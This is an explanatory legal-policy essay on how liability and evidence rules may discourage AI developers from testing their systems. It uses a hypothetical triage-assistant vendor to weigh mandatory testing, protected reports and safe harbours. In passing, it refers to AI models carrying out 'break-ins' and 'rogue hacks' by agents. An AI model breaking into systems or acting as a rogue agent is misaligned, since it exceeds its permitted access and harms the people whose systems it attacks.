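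Boyko and Vacca (2007), in *Who Knew?*, describe how courts disagree about whether to admit evidence of changes that a defendant made after an injury but before learning of it. In a 1985 case about a child scalded in a hot spring, Oregon's Supreme Court admitted evidence that the owner had put up stronger warning signs before learning of the accident. In 1991, Iowa's Supreme Court excluded evidence that a surgeon had begun to warn patients about AIDS after a transfusion that he did not yet know was infected. It reasoned that the rule excluding such evidence should also encourage people who make a change simply because they see that one is needed.

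In 1987 a federal appeals court applied the rule to a fix that the defendant had decided on before the accident, but treated the decision itself as admissible. The patient's lawyer should therefore ask for the vendor's list of planned changes as it stood on the day of the patient's call. California offers another route because its highest court held in 1974 that the state's version of the rule does not apply to strict liability claims.

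Most federal appeals courts that have considered the question let plaintiffs introduce a defendant's investigation of an accident, even when they can't introduce the repair that followed. A plaintiff could therefore introduce the triage vendor's memo on why the old assistant failed, but not its new filter.

### How liability can discourage testing

A company therefore has an incentive to fix faults without studying them. This incentive exists even before an accident, because a plaintiff could later use a test report to show what the company knew and, as Ramakrishnan adds, to help prove causation. Makers of cars, chemicals and consumer goods have the same incentive, but their regulators can demand tests, reports or recalls. AI developers have no comparable regulator, and society relies heavily on them to discover risks that nobody yet understands well.

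To illustrate the triage vendor's incentive, suppose a test costs $50,000 and a successful claim costs $100,000. Suppose also that injured callers who sue win 30 per cent of the time if the vendor never tested, 80 per cent if it found the fault and did nothing, and 10 per cent if it found the fault and bought Filter A.

| What the vendor does | Injuries a year | Yearly cost if 1 in 8 injured callers sues | Yearly cost if half sue |
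|---|---|---|---|
| Never tests | 40 | $150,000 | $600,000 |
| Tests and does nothing | 40 | $450,000 | $1,650,000 |
| Tests and buys Filter A | 5 | $456,000 | $475,000 |

If 1 in 8 sues, ignorance is by far the cheapest choice, although testing and buying the filter would spare 35 people a year. It stays cheapest, at $400,000, even if courts treat a failure to test as harshly as a failure to act. Testing and buying the filter becomes cheaper only when about 39 per cent of injured callers sue, and most may never learn that the advice was wrong. (These figures leave out punitive damages and lost business.)

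Strict liability would not solve the problem. Evidence of bad conduct would still expose the company to punitive damages, and evidence that its product caused harm would become more damaging, because causation would be most of what the plaintiff had to prove. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish its model's weights. Victims of a cyberattack would find it harder to trace the attack to a downloaded model than to one that the developer runs and logs, so publishing the weights carries less liability even though it is riskier. Under negligence law, a jury could at least treat that choice as careless.

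Ramakrishnan does not measure how much testing AI companies have avoided for fear of lawsuits. Anthropic's published inquiry into its models' break-ins shows that a company may disclose damaging facts despite the risk of being sued. Ramakrishnan accepts that narrow self-interest does not drive every decision at these companies, but thinks it unwise to assume that they are much more altruistic than other manufacturers.

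Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want the makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability, to push companies to combat rogue agents. By Ramakrishnan's reasoning, that liability would also give companies more reason not to record what they find, unless the law required them to look.

### Mandatory testing, protected reports and safe harbours

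A legal duty to test would prevent vendors from choosing to stay ignorant of their models' faults. Ramakrishnan considers such regulation necessary for frontier developers, with independent parties empowered to check their work, because he doubts that any change to liability rules can remove the incentive to stay ignorant. Such a test is hard to specify. A vendor that must try 1,000 urgent messages has no legal reason to try more, or to pick the hardest ones, and a fixed test soon becomes outdated when models change every few weeks. The cost would also burden a small vendor more than a large developer. An outside tester who chose new messages each time would solve some of these problems, and negligence claims could still cover what the test missed.

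Another proposal is to keep safety reports out of court, as federal law does for accident reports by the National Transportation Safety Board. The *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Reconsideration* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) barred the *Benavides* plaintiffs from using the Board's report on an earlier Autopilot crash. Congress wanted the Board to speak freely and wanted litigants to have no motive to influence its findings. The rule deprives plaintiffs of expert investigators' conclusions, but they can still use individual investigators' factual reports, and the *Benavides* plaintiffs still won.

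That law protects a public body's analysis and leaves the company's files open to discovery. Extending it to a company's internal tests would hurt plaintiffs far more, because it would hide the 4-in-1,000 result, the triage patient's best evidence. A narrower law could protect what a company tells a regulator about the causes of a failure, but not the test results or the call log. The public would at least get something in return for the secrecy, unlike when Workday claimed privilege over its bias tests.

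Safe harbours go furthest, by protecting companies that meet set conditions. Texas's AI statute, in force since January 2026, gives a defence to companies that discover a violation through their own testing or substantially follow a recognised risk framework. The defence applies only when the state's attorney general sues, so it would not affect an injured patient's claim. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in 2025, would shield developers from some civil suits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers publish technical documentation. The triage patient used the assistant without a professional, so the bill would probably not affect her claim either.

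The argument against safe harbours is that they turn a minimum standard into the whole duty of care. If a safe harbour accepted up to 5 errors in 1,000, the triage vendor would qualify with 4 and could leave out Filter A, and 35 people a year would suffer injuries that a reasonable precaution would have prevented. A rebuttable presumption would be safer. The court would presume that the vendor took reasonable care because it had tested, but the patient could rebut this by proving that spending $400,000 would have prevented $3.5 million of harm.
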